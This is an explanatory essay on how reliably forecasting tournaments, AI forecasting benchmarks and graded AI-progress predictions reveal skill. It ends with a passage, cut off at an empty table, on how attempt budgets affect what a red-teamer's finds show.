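Nearly perfect forecasters give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same score, almost as if they were one contestant. Forecasters with moderate errors give answers scattered around those. Most do worse, but among a hundred of them, a few will happen to have erred toward what actually occurred on most questions, and one of those few wins. Very large errors lower a contestant's score too much for luck to make up the difference.

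This is another way a winner can be less skilled than lower-ranked forecasters. Unlike Denrell and Fang's model, it doesn't require anyone to overreact to signals. The effect is milder than it sounds, because the 100th most accurate of 300 forecasters is still well above average.

The effect weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. Aldous moved the range of errors up in steps, from 0–0.3 to 0.15–0.45, and less accurate contestants soon had a lower chance of winning, as one would expect. Winners were still less concentrated among the very best than most people would guess. The formula for 50–50 questions explains the change. Going from an error of zero to 0.1 worsens the expected score by 1 point and raises the standard deviation of luck by 1 point. Going from 0.15 to 0.25 adds the same amount of luck but worsens the expected score by 4 points. The best contestants also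 stop giving identical answers once they make errors, so some of them get lucky too.

The paradox became stronger when Aldous let the size of the errors vary from question to question. When he had half the contestants systematically guess too high and the other half too low, contestants near the top often won if the events happened about as often as their probabilities implied.

He considers it a serious weakness that the simulation treats contestants' errors as independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. If they share most of their errors, fewer of them can get well ahead of the others by luck alone. The simulation therefore shows that 100 questions can fail to identify the best forecaster, but not how often this happens in real tournaments.

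### The Good Judgment Project

Aldous points out that the best-known research programme on forecasting, the Good Judgment Project, relied on the assumption he was questioning, that doing well in a tournament is strong evidence of ability. The project was one of five university-based groups in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years.

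The first year began in September 2011 with 2,246 participants. The researchers randomly assigned them to twelve combinations of training and teamwork. Some forecast alone and others in teams of up to 25. Participants chose which questions to answer and could update their forecasts until a question closed. By the end of the year, 85 questions had closed, and the average participant had answered 48.

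The researchers then took the five best performers from each of the twelve conditions, roughly the top 2% overall, and called these 60 people superforecasters. Choosing within conditions meant that nobody was picked merely for having received better training. In the second year, the superforecasters worked in five elite teams of 12, and 114 more questions closed.

The table compares second-year scores by when people made their forecasts. These scores run from 0 to 2, so on yes-or-no questions they are twice the Brier scores used so far.

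| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Regular teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Mellers and colleagues reasoned that if the first year's top scores were luck, the superforecasters would fall back toward the average in the second year. They found no evidence of this. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) also analyzed those two years, covering 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, and found forecasting skill "surprisingly consistent over time".

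The book *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and journalist Dan Gardner, popularized two other figures from the project. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and the next, and reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the same numbers and adds that the correlation covers all forecasters. It also describes the 30% who lost superforecaster status as a sign of some regression to the mean.

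These figures are hard to reconcile if only the forecasters' own skill carried over. In a normal distribution, the top 2% score about 2.4 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.65, they should score about 1.6 standard deviations above average the next year, and only about a quarter should be in the top 2% again. If 70% stayed at the top and the group's lead didn't shrink, something else must explain the difference. Exceptional forecasters may be more common than a normal distribution implies, but the superforecasters also had advantages in the second year that they lacked in the first.

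### How much of the persistence comes from the forecasters themselves?

The superforecasters' most obvious new advantage was working in elite teams, where each could share information and criticism with eleven other excellent forecasters. Mellers and colleagues compare the effect to a "steroid injection". Any benefit from the teams would hide regression to the mean, because it would arrive just as good luck from the first year disappeared. A test that separated the two effects would have left a random half of the 60 superforecasters working as before.

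*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) later tried to isolate the effect of teamwork in the project's data. It used regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff, who should be nearly alike in other ways, and found that teamwork itself improved forecasts. The project's researchers also attribute only part of the superforecasters' success to selection. In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015), Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters were "partly discovered and partly created".

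Part of the superforecasters' lead may also come from effort. In the second year they averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. Someone who keeps updating can use late news, which makes any question easier. But updating can't explain the whole lead, because superforecasters were already well ahead in the first week.

In a reanalysis titled *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model to separate forecasting ability from strategic choices, such as which questions to answer and when. Once they controlled for these choices, the benefits of teams and training mostly shrank or vanished, and in some cases reversed. Superforecasters also differed from other participants in their strategic habits, so it is difficult to tell what explains their success.

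In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are part of the skill. She proposes running an experiment with her critics in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

Whether good timing and question choice should count as skill depends partly on what an employer needs. Somebody who monitors the news all year and revises estimates promptly is useful, so good timing should count. But if the employer picks the questions and sets the deadline, a talent for avoiding hard questions doesn't help. Superforecasters answered 95 of the second year's questions on average, compared with 61 for members of regular teams, so they had less room to be choosy and this talent probably wasn't their main advantage.

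Other estimates of persistence are lower than 0.65. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between the project's leaderboard rankings in successive later seasons. For participants who traded on prediction markets instead of stating probabilities, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. If the right figure is around 0.4, forecasters from the top 2% should score about one standard deviation above average the next season. That would still be better than about five in six participants, but much less exceptional than their first score.

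Atanasov and Himmelstein also studied 515 of the project's forecasters who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions in half and found a correlation of 0.74 between scores on the two halves, even though each half had only about 21 questions on average. Whole seasons have many more questions, so the correlation between seasons should be higher than 0.74 unless the forecasters or the world change in lasting ways. It is much lower, which suggests that some advantages last for a season and then fade. For example, a forecaster may know a lot about that year's main crisis or have more free time than usual. Estimating r from a single test counts that kind of luck as skill.

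### Why both results can hold

MacKay and Aldous show that a tournament with 100 questions may fail to identify its best forecaster. The Good Judgment Project selected people based on no more than 85 questions, and they stayed very good. Both findings can be true, mainly because finding the single best forecaster is much harder than finding a group of good ones.

The differences between real participants were large. In the first week of a question, superforecasters led untrained people working alone by 0.21 on the project's scale, or about 0.105 on the usual one. This is ten times the penalty for being off by 10 points. If two such forecasters typically differ by 0.35 in their probabilities, MacKay's test puts the gap at about two standard deviations after only 48 questions. (Part of that gap came from teamwork, so the first-year differences were probably smaller.)

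Ranking the superforecasters against one another would take far longer. According to AI Impacts, Doug Lorch had the best score among them in the second year, at 0.14. That is strong evidence that he was much better than the average participant, but weak evidence that he was better than the runner-up, for the same reason that MacKay's 0.002 lead meant little.

The project also chose 60 people instead of one. Some of them had surely been lucky, but a few mistaken choices have little effect on the later average of 60 people. A tournament of this length is therefore more reliable for hiring a panel of good forecasters than for hiring only the champion.

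Finally, real forecasters were probably further from the true probabilities and less independent than Aldous's best contestants. Both differences make it more likely that the top-ranked forecasters are among the most skilled.

### What prizes do to forecasts

The Brier score rewards honesty only if forecasters want the best possible expected score, and a prize for coming first gives them a different aim. Someone in third place with a few questions left can't win by giving the same probabilities as the leader. Saying 100% instead of an honest 55% makes a bad score more likely, but also raises the chance of overtaking everyone. MacKay warns that any reward that depends on passing a threshold creates the same problem, including a bonus for a weather forecaster whose score is good enough.

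The leader has the opposite incentive. Near the end of the York tournament, MacKay replaced his own probabilities with more cautious ones to protect his lead. He then noticed that the new probabilities almost matched the bookmakers' odds, which his head of department had been submitting all along.

Computer scientists have studied forecasting contests as games. According to Aldous's summary of work by Witkowski and colleagues (2018), forecasters who care only about winning do best under the usual scoring by reporting probabilities they don't believe. Other scoring methods can restore the incentive to be honest and are more likely to identify the best forecasters.

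Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest to estimate how much a forecaster can gain by exaggerating. The contest had five questions about quantities, and a perfect forecaster competed against 30 others for prizes that went to the top three. When the perfect forecaster answered honestly, it finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%.

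These last two numbers are slightly inflated by a winner's curse, because Sempere and Lawsen reported the best of the many distortions they tried, and each estimate has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The gain from some distortion is clear, but the difference between 16.2% and 17.3% could be chance. They also found that the incentive to distort an answer was much weaker once a contest had about ten questions.

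Exaggeration can also mislead anyone who later studies the winning forecasts, because they may not show what the winner actually believed.

A prestigious title can create incentives similar to those of a cash prize. When Sempere and Lawsen were writing, people could become superforecasters by making more than 100 forecasts on the public site Good Judgment Open and finishing in the top 2%. The original project paid participants a flat fee regardless of accuracy, but it also published leaderboards and gave its best performers a prestigious name.

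Scoring rules can distort behaviour even without prizes. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.16 and wants to improve it. She should skip every question with a true chance between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that chance exactly, because her expected score on it would be worse than 0.16. Tournaments can remove this incentive by requiring everyone to answer the same questions, or reduce it by comparing people only on questions they share.

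Sempere and Lawsen found a stranger incentive on Good Judgment Open, which weighted scores by how much of a question's lifetime a forecast covered. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". If the event happens, the forecast from those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who says q for the first two weeks and zero afterwards therefore expects

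0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

which is lowest when q is about 74%. The rule rewarded someone who believed 10% for saying 74%. An outsider who saw the event happen would have credited that person with a bold and accurate call.

### Spotting skill before the results are in

Measuring skill in a tournament requires many questions and a wait for their outcomes. Atanasov and Himmelstein looked for signs of skill that appear sooner. Using the same 515 forecasters, they measured each sign on half of a person's questions, or with a separate test or questionnaire, and compared it with the person's accuracy on the other half. In the table, a higher number means a stronger association with better forecasts.

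| Sign of skill | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Making small updates | 0.45 |
| Making frequent updates | 0.32 |
| Tests of reasoning and numeracy | 0.27 |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Questionnaire on open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | About 0 |
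| Self-rated expertise | 0 |

Past accuracy is still the best guide to a forecaster's skill, but closeness to the crowd is surprisingly good. A proxy score measures this closeness. It is calculated like a Brier score, but with the crowd's combined forecast in place of the outcome, so it is available as soon as several people have answered. It works because a crowd's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, an earlier study compared pairs of forecasters after 30 questions and found that the one with the better proxy score was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time.

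Proxy scores penalize a forecaster who is right when the crowd is wrong, at least until the outcome is known, even though that forecaster may be exactly the person an employer wants. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a separate experiment in which proxy scores were slightly better at identifying weak forecasters than outstanding ones. The scores are also easy to game if entrants can see the crowd's forecast. Lawsen, who was among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus in 2021, thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months just by copying the crowd on many questions.

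How people revise their forecasts is harder to fake without doing the work. Accurate forecasters tended to revise them often and by small amounts. When Atanasov and Himmelstein combined all the signs that don't require outcomes, the best predictor of accuracy was closeness to the crowd on first forecasts, followed by confidence, measured by how far those forecasts were from an even split. Frequent updating also helped predict accuracy, but self-rated expertise and education added nothing.

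Tests can help identify accurate forecasters before anyone has made a forecast. Two short, freely available tests, one of numeracy and one of resisting tempting wrong answers, did as well as a longer set that included commercial tests. Another test checks whether a person's probability judgements are consistent with one another. Scores on its 18-item version had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy in a study with 11 forecasting questions, and the correlation for a 9-item version was 0.39. These results are promising, but 11 questions are few, and the correlations may not hold in a different group.

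An employer can also use these signs when applying shrinkage, by adjusting a newcomer's short record toward the average for forecasters with similar test results and updating habits.

The signs would be most valuable for forecasts about the distant future, where a record of accuracy takes too long to build. Atanasov and Himmelstein consider a tournament on risks to humanity's survival, with some questions lasting a hundred years, and expect closeness to the crowd to be the most useful measure there. But the questions in their data stayed open for only about three and a half months on average. Scores based on closeness to the crowd are only as reliable as the crowd's forecasts, and nobody has yet been able to check how accurate crowds are a century ahead.

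## Recent records: AI systems that forecast and people who forecast AI

Since 2024 Metaculus has run a series of tournaments, now called FutureEval, in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions over the same period. The results show how quickly AI forecasting as a whole has improved, but they are much weaker evidence of how well any particular system forecasts, even one that finished first.

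### A team of bots against a team of professionals

Each season the bots answer several hundred questions, on subjects from elections to petrol prices. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus recruits for their past accuracy and clear reasoning, answer about a hundred of these, picked largely at random. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. As Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains, Metaculus combines ten bots into one team and the ten professionals into another, usually by taking the median forecast. It then gives the bot team a score on each question:

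100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the professionals gave it 60% and the bots 50%, the bots score −18. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
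| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

On average, the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did in the second quarter of 2025, and about 1% less by spring 2026. The improvement is about four standard errors, so luck is a poor explanation. The bots improved on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical questions alike, so a change in the mix of questions doesn't explain it either.

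The further change from −1.25 to −0.26 could easily be luck. Wilson gives it a p-value of 0.784, which means that if the true gap had stayed the same, the results would have moved at least this much 78% of the time. The p-value for the summer gap itself is 0.935, which is no evidence of a difference but doesn't prove the teams are equal. It implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the interval in the last row of the table is wide enough that either the professionals or the bots could be clearly better.

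In spring, the average scores showed almost no gap between the professionals and the bots, but a count of wins favoured the professionals. According to Metaculus, they did better on 64% of the questions, although many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the questions were unrelated and each team had an even chance on each, the professionals would do that well less than 1% of the time.

### Why the bots qualify on other questions

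In spring 2026 Metaculus had 173 bots to choose from. If it had picked the ten that did best on the 99 questions the professionals answered, and then compared the bot team with the professionals on those same questions, the winner's curse would have inflated the bot team's score.

By a rough calculation, luck moves a good bot's average score over 99 questions by about 4 points. If all 173 bots were equally skilled and their luck were unrelated, the top ten would score about two standard deviations, or 8 points, above average by luck alone. The real figure would be lower, because the bots differ in skill and tend to make the same mistakes. But even a fifth of those 8 points would have been enough to hide the professionals' 1.25-point lead.

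Metaculus chooses the bot team by its members' results on the bot-only questions, which it compares to a "qualification tournament". In spring, 198 of these questions had usable results. Metaculus then uses the 99 questions that were not bot-only as a held-out test. The professionals qualified through earlier tournaments, so neither team gets credit for the luck that helped its members qualify.

One kind of luck can still affect the result, because both sets of questions come from the same few months. A bot that happened to expect higher oil prices could qualify for the team because prices rose, then benefit from the same rise when the team is tested. Choosing the team on one season and testing it on the next would remove this advantage, but bot makers change their programs so often that the second season might test different systems.

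The qualifying rounds do identify skilled bots. In summer, the ten chosen bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Picking the single best bot is harder. In spring, the top ten averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 on Metaculus's scale for comparing individuals. The intervals were about 8.5 points wide, too wide to show that even the first-placed bot, GreeneiBot2, was better than the tenth.

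As in the Good Judgment Project, a high rank in Metaculus's bot tournaments is a sign of lasting ability, but first place is hard to keep. Three of the ten bots on the team from the tournament in the second quarter of 2025 finished in the top ten in spring 2026. With 173 entrants, chance alone would have produced less than one repeat on average. The 2025 champion, Panshul42, wasn't among the three.

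A bot may also keep the same name while the program behind it changes. Entrants may switch to a newer language model or rewrite their instructions in the middle of a season, so a good record partly reflects the maker's work. Metaculus's own bots are more stable, and one of them shows how quickly the competition improved. It ran GPT-4o with nearly the same instructions throughout and came 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and finally 82nd of 96. The bot had probably not become much worse, but its rivals had better models.

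### What an AI victory in the Metaculus Cup adds

The Cup victory in September 2026 got far more attention than the summer FutureEval result, though it rests on about half as many questions and included no comparison between teams chosen in advance. The victory shows that the winning system is very probably much better than an ordinary entrant. But fifty questions can't show that it is better than the runner-up, for the reasons MacKay gives. They also can't show that AI systems in general are better than the best people.

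The Cup win is some evidence that the best AI systems have caught up with the best people. Suppose an AI would win half of all Cups if the two were level, and one in ten if AI were still clearly behind. A single win then multiplies the odds that they are level by five. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 83% confident that AI has caught up. A forecaster who had already seen the spring FutureEval result would learn less from the Cup, because that result gave good reason to expect a close contest. Even so, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus users gave only a 15% chance of a bot winning that summer.

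The chance of an AI victory also depends on how many AI systems enter. If five people and five AI systems, all equally good, are the only serious contenders, an AI wins half the time. With fifteen AI systems and five people, an AI wins three quarters of the time, although nobody has become better at forecasting. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, de Neufville reports, and the leader, laertes, had 661 points to the best human's 621.

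Some of the AI systems' advantages should carry over to the next contest, so they count as skill in the sense used here. De Neufville describes Preseen's system reading election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files and following Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans. Few people would do either for one question out of fifty. The autumn Cup, which Metaculus is running until 1 January 2027, gives the summer's winner a new set of questions.

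### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half from regularly updated data such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems whose results were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

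The p-value for Google DeepMind's system means that a forecaster exactly as good as the superforecasters would trail them by that much about one time in seven. This is weak evidence that the system is worse, but not evidence that it is equally good. A "statistically indistinguishable" result is also more likely with fewer questions, because a noisier comparison can detect only larger gaps. The institute is careful to describe the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

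The scores themselves were very close. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, against 62.8 for ordinary people. The scale is

100 × (1 − √Brier score)

so someone who answers 50% to everything gets 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. Converted back, the gap between 68.9 and 68.8 is about 0.0006 in Brier score, far too small for anyone to measure reliably.

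However, ForecastBench picks the best AI system from hundreds of entries using the same questions that determine the system's score. The winner's curse therefore inflates that score somewhat, but not the superforecasters' median, which was a single entry from the start. Metaculus's qualifying round removes this advantage.

The two sides also answered different questions. ForecastBench last collected the superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, when 39 of them each forecast once, and it adjusts everyone's scores for the difficulty of their questions. The institute warns that this comparison becomes less reliable with time. The adjustment also changes the superforecasters' score over time, even though their forecasts stay the same. Dominus found that their published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the questions that set the scale had become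 harder for the markets. The superforecasters' accuracy relative to the market hadn't changed.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied to the parity claim eight days later. It mainly objected that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI has matched superforecasters at their best, since they normally work in teams and update often. It is a weaker objection to the narrower finding, since the median of 39 people's forecasts already provides much of the benefit of a crowd.

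A worse problem is that few of the market questions the humans forecast have resolved. By August 2026, 57 had, roughly as many as in a Metaculus Cup, and they count for half of the superforecasters' overall score. Dominus checked whether those questions happened to suit the superforecasters and found that correcting for the mix of questions barely changed the result. That removes one possible bias, but with only 57 questions, luck could still have a large effect on the score.

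Good Judgment also relies on a few striking successes. It notes that superforecasters were 100% sure the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in September 2025, while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.0064. A long series of such decisions would be much better evidence than one selected meeting. Good Judgment also says in its reply that Metaculus's professionals lead AI "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in either 2026 season.

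The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. ForecastBench was still gathering them when Harford wrote, so the comparison depended on the 2024 forecasts. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) also cited the July finding as the evidence from ForecastBench. Good Judgment expects a new round run like the old one to "merely reset the clock" on the problem. A new round would at least let people and AI systems answer the same questions again.

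### Two entries that seemed to beat the market

In Dominus's August analysis, two of ForecastBench's 527 entries beat the market price before correction for the number of tests: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017).

Chance alone would produce about two such results. Of the 527 entries, 437 were clearly worse than the market, so luck was unlikely to lift them above it. The other 90 might be about as good as the market. If none of them had a real advantage, about 2.5% of them, or 2.2 entries, would still appear to beat it. Dominus applied a correction designed to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries. With 527 tests, a p-value of 0.004 passes only if more than 40 entries have p-values that low. Only Cassi's two entries did, so neither result survived.

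Dominus argues that we can still read these two results without the correction, because other people had already singled them out in July. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, before anyone knew the outcomes. The institute named Cassi's system because it topped the leaderboard, and many of the questions that put it there were probably in the August test too. Only questions that resolved after July could give the system a new test.

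Dominus also calculates that someone who copied the market price shown with each question would score about 70.9, and that three quarters of the leaderboard's entries score no higher. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 when they weren't shown the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 when they were. A score of 68 therefore looks respectable but shows no ability beyond what the market price supplied. Cassi's system scored 5.7 points more than copying the price would, and the superforecasters 4.7 more, so both probably add some forecasting ability of their own.

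### Fortunes made by trading

Some AI companies cite profits instead of tournament scores. Besides the founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, Alexander met one who reported beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market rising. Neither claim comes with a count of similar systems that lost money.

An unskilled bettor who makes only fair bets and pays no fees has at most a 35 in 2,000,000 chance, or about 1 in 57,000, of turning $35 into $2 million, as the Kalshi system reportedly did. No betting strategy can improve on this, because fair bets leave the expected amount of money unchanged. If a thousand such people had tried, the chance that any of them would have succeeded is below 2%. Luck becomes a good explanation only if tens of thousands of people bet this recklessly, so if the account is accurate, the system almost certainly had a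 real advantage.

The stock-market result is easier to explain by luck. Suppose the 25% came from a single year, and that luck typically moves such a portfolio's annual return by 15 percentage points. About 5% of companies with no skill would do this well, or two or three out of fifty. The founder acknowledged it could be luck but said the company had also beaten Kalshi and Polymarket, another prediction market, by similar margins. Results from separate markets would make luck less likely, unless the company chose its three best markets out of many.

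A system's advantage may be real and still not last, because few comparable opportunities may remain. When Alexander asked the first founder whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

### How far the progress extends

Taken together, the tournaments support the conclusion that the best AI systems were well behind top human forecasters in the middle of 2025 and close to them a year later. This conclusion doesn't depend on the Cup, Cassi or anyone's trading account. Alexander notes that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two critics of predictions of imminent superintelligence, expected AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because so much of the remaining error is unavoidable. The narrowing gap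 is equally consistent with their expectation and with the view that AI will soon overtake people.

A good forecasting record also doesn't guarantee good answers to other kinds of question. Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months and ask only whether something will happen. Decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they adopted some policy. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Its researchers expected this ability to improve gradually and were preparing a new test. Until they have results, a Cup winner's record is a poor guide to how good its policy advice is.

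### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People who forecast AI are harder to assess than AI systems that forecast, because the important outcomes are usually years away. One of the best records comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022 and describes in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The participants, 169 superforecasters and subject experts, made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute graded the results itself. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall.

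This record avoids the usual problem of selecting forecasters because one of the predictions being judged came true. The institute recruited everyone before the questions resolved, choosing superforecasters for their accuracy on other questions and experts for their knowledge, and it scored both groups in full.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the tournament's organisers wanted to find out whether people who are accurate in the short term also make different long-term forecasts, such as estimates of the risk of human extinction. If so, that would be a reason to give some risk estimates more weight than others. The near-term results give no reason to favour either superforecasters or experts, because neither group was more accurate overall.

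Within each group, 38 questions are too few to rank individuals who are close in ability. The questions also cover very different subjects, and a person may be accurate about solar power and carbon capture because of knowledge that has no bearing on AI. The AI questions aren't independent either. Faster progress than expected pushes many of them in the same direction, so someone who got ten of those right may only have been right about the pace of progress.

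Forecasters seem to have shared an error of this kind. Alexander writes that top human and AI superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of math questions, before the end of the year. A single 5% event coming true proves little, because one in twenty such events should happen. Repeated surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, though a list of surprises is less informative than a list of every forecast. The error also makes people who boldly predict fast AI progress look good as a group, just as one rise in inflation can make everyone who always expects high inflation look good.

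### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to "AI 2027"

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", that described the next five years of AI in story form. OpenAI hired him about a year later. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario "AI 2027" as a sequel. In 2025 *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog, said a reader could mistake the 2021 post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since.

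Alexander's praise is an overall impression, without a list of claims marked right or wrong, and he isn't an independent grader because he helped write "AI 2027". The story is also impressive in a way that a tally could miss, since a detailed story can go wrong in many more ways than a single prediction. But people noticed this story after it had held up for several years. To know how much of that was luck, we would need to know how many other people wrote detailed AI scenarios around 2021 and how theirs turned out.

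"AI 2027" is a better test because it was already famous when its predictions came due. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. On quantitative measures, it found that AI had progressed overall at about 65% of the predicted pace.

That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them into categories gives a pace of 58% to 66%, while *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports a mean of 75% and a median of 84% over the individual predictions. Kokotajlo's team graded its own predictions, but it chose the less flattering figure as its headline, which makes the grading more credible. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's final step from fully automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029 instead of during 2027. The grading covers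 only 2025, so it doesn't reflect AI progress in 2026.

Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and Alexander says AI keeps advancing faster than leading forecasters expect. But in 2025 it advanced more slowly than a famous fast scenario predicted. Counting hits is misleading here because someone who judged both forecasts by whether "AI progress was fast" would score the scenario as fully correct, even though a forecaster who expected something between the two would have been more accurate.

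The *AI 2027 Tracker*, whose author has no connection with the scenario's writers, also grades the predictions in "AI 2027". Each prediction has its own page, with evidence for and against it and one of six grades, from "confirmed" to "not yet testable". AI agents collect the evidence, and the author approves each change of grade. But the author partly calibrates the grades against the AI Futures Project's own, so the two sets of grades will agree more often than fully independent ones would.

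A prediction that looks precise can still require judgment to grade. "AI 2027" predicted scores on OSWorld, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, but a corrected version later replaced the original test. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that the switch raised one model's score from 28% to 36% and lowered another's from 38% to 31%. The post treats the new version as close enough to the original, which is reasonable. But a gap of seven or eight points can decide whether a forecast counts as a hit, and a grader who admires the forecaster may grade such cases generously without noticing.

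The most important predictions usually resolve last. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard named after the widely read 2024 essay it grades, marks as wrong the essay's claim that American companies' secret methods would give them a lasting lead. It leaves open the claim that AI will do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and it lists superintelligence as pending. The grader also does not count two claims as successes despite favourable headlines. An early score for such a scenario mostly measures its supporting details, which the author could get right while being wrong about the central claim, or vice versa.

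### The loudest predictions

Other graders start from the predictions that got the most attention. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 claims it calls the "loudest". By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one was a hit. One of the four misses was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The ledger graded this by whether demand for radiologists had fallen, and their number in the US grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That is a fair test of the advice, but it doesn't directly measure whether AI reads scans better than radiologists do.

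One hit in five doesn't show that people who forecast AI are usually wrong. Bold predictions attract attention because most people think they won't come true, so a list of the most prominent ones should contain many misses even if the people who made them are reliable on ordinary questions. Five claims from several people are also too few to judge any one forecaster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky won a bet with Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard that July with 35 points out of 42. How strongly this result favors Yudkowsky as a forecaster depends on the probabilities each of them gave, which are lost if people remember only who won. If one forecaster had said 20% and the other 10%, both would have thought a gold medal unlikely, and the result would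 only double the odds that the first understood AI better.

Surveys that collect everyone's forecasts in advance avoid much of this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses one such survey, run by the AI Digest. Because all the answers are on file, an analyst who finds a startlingly accurate forecast can count how many people took part and how many made equally bold forecasts that failed.

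## What a red-team find says about the red-teamer

Readers can learn very little about a red-teamer's skill from a find unless they know how many tries it took, a number called the attempt budget. A red-teamer can usually keep trying until something works, and published accounts often leave out the number of tries. A forecasting tournament has a fixed list of questions, so readers can see how many chances each entrant had to be right.

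### How the chance of a find grows

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

because (1 − p)^K is the chance that all of them fail. Take two equally skilled red-teamers, each with a 1% chance per attempt. One makes 10 attempts and has about a 10% chance of finding something. The other makes 392 and has a 98% chance. People who only hear about finds will probably hear about the second red-teamer and not the first.

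The table adds a weaker red-teamer, who has a 0.1% chance of a find per attempt. The last column shows how much a find should multiply the odds that it came from the better red-teamer.

| Attempts | Weaker red-teamer finds something | Better red-teamer finds something | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
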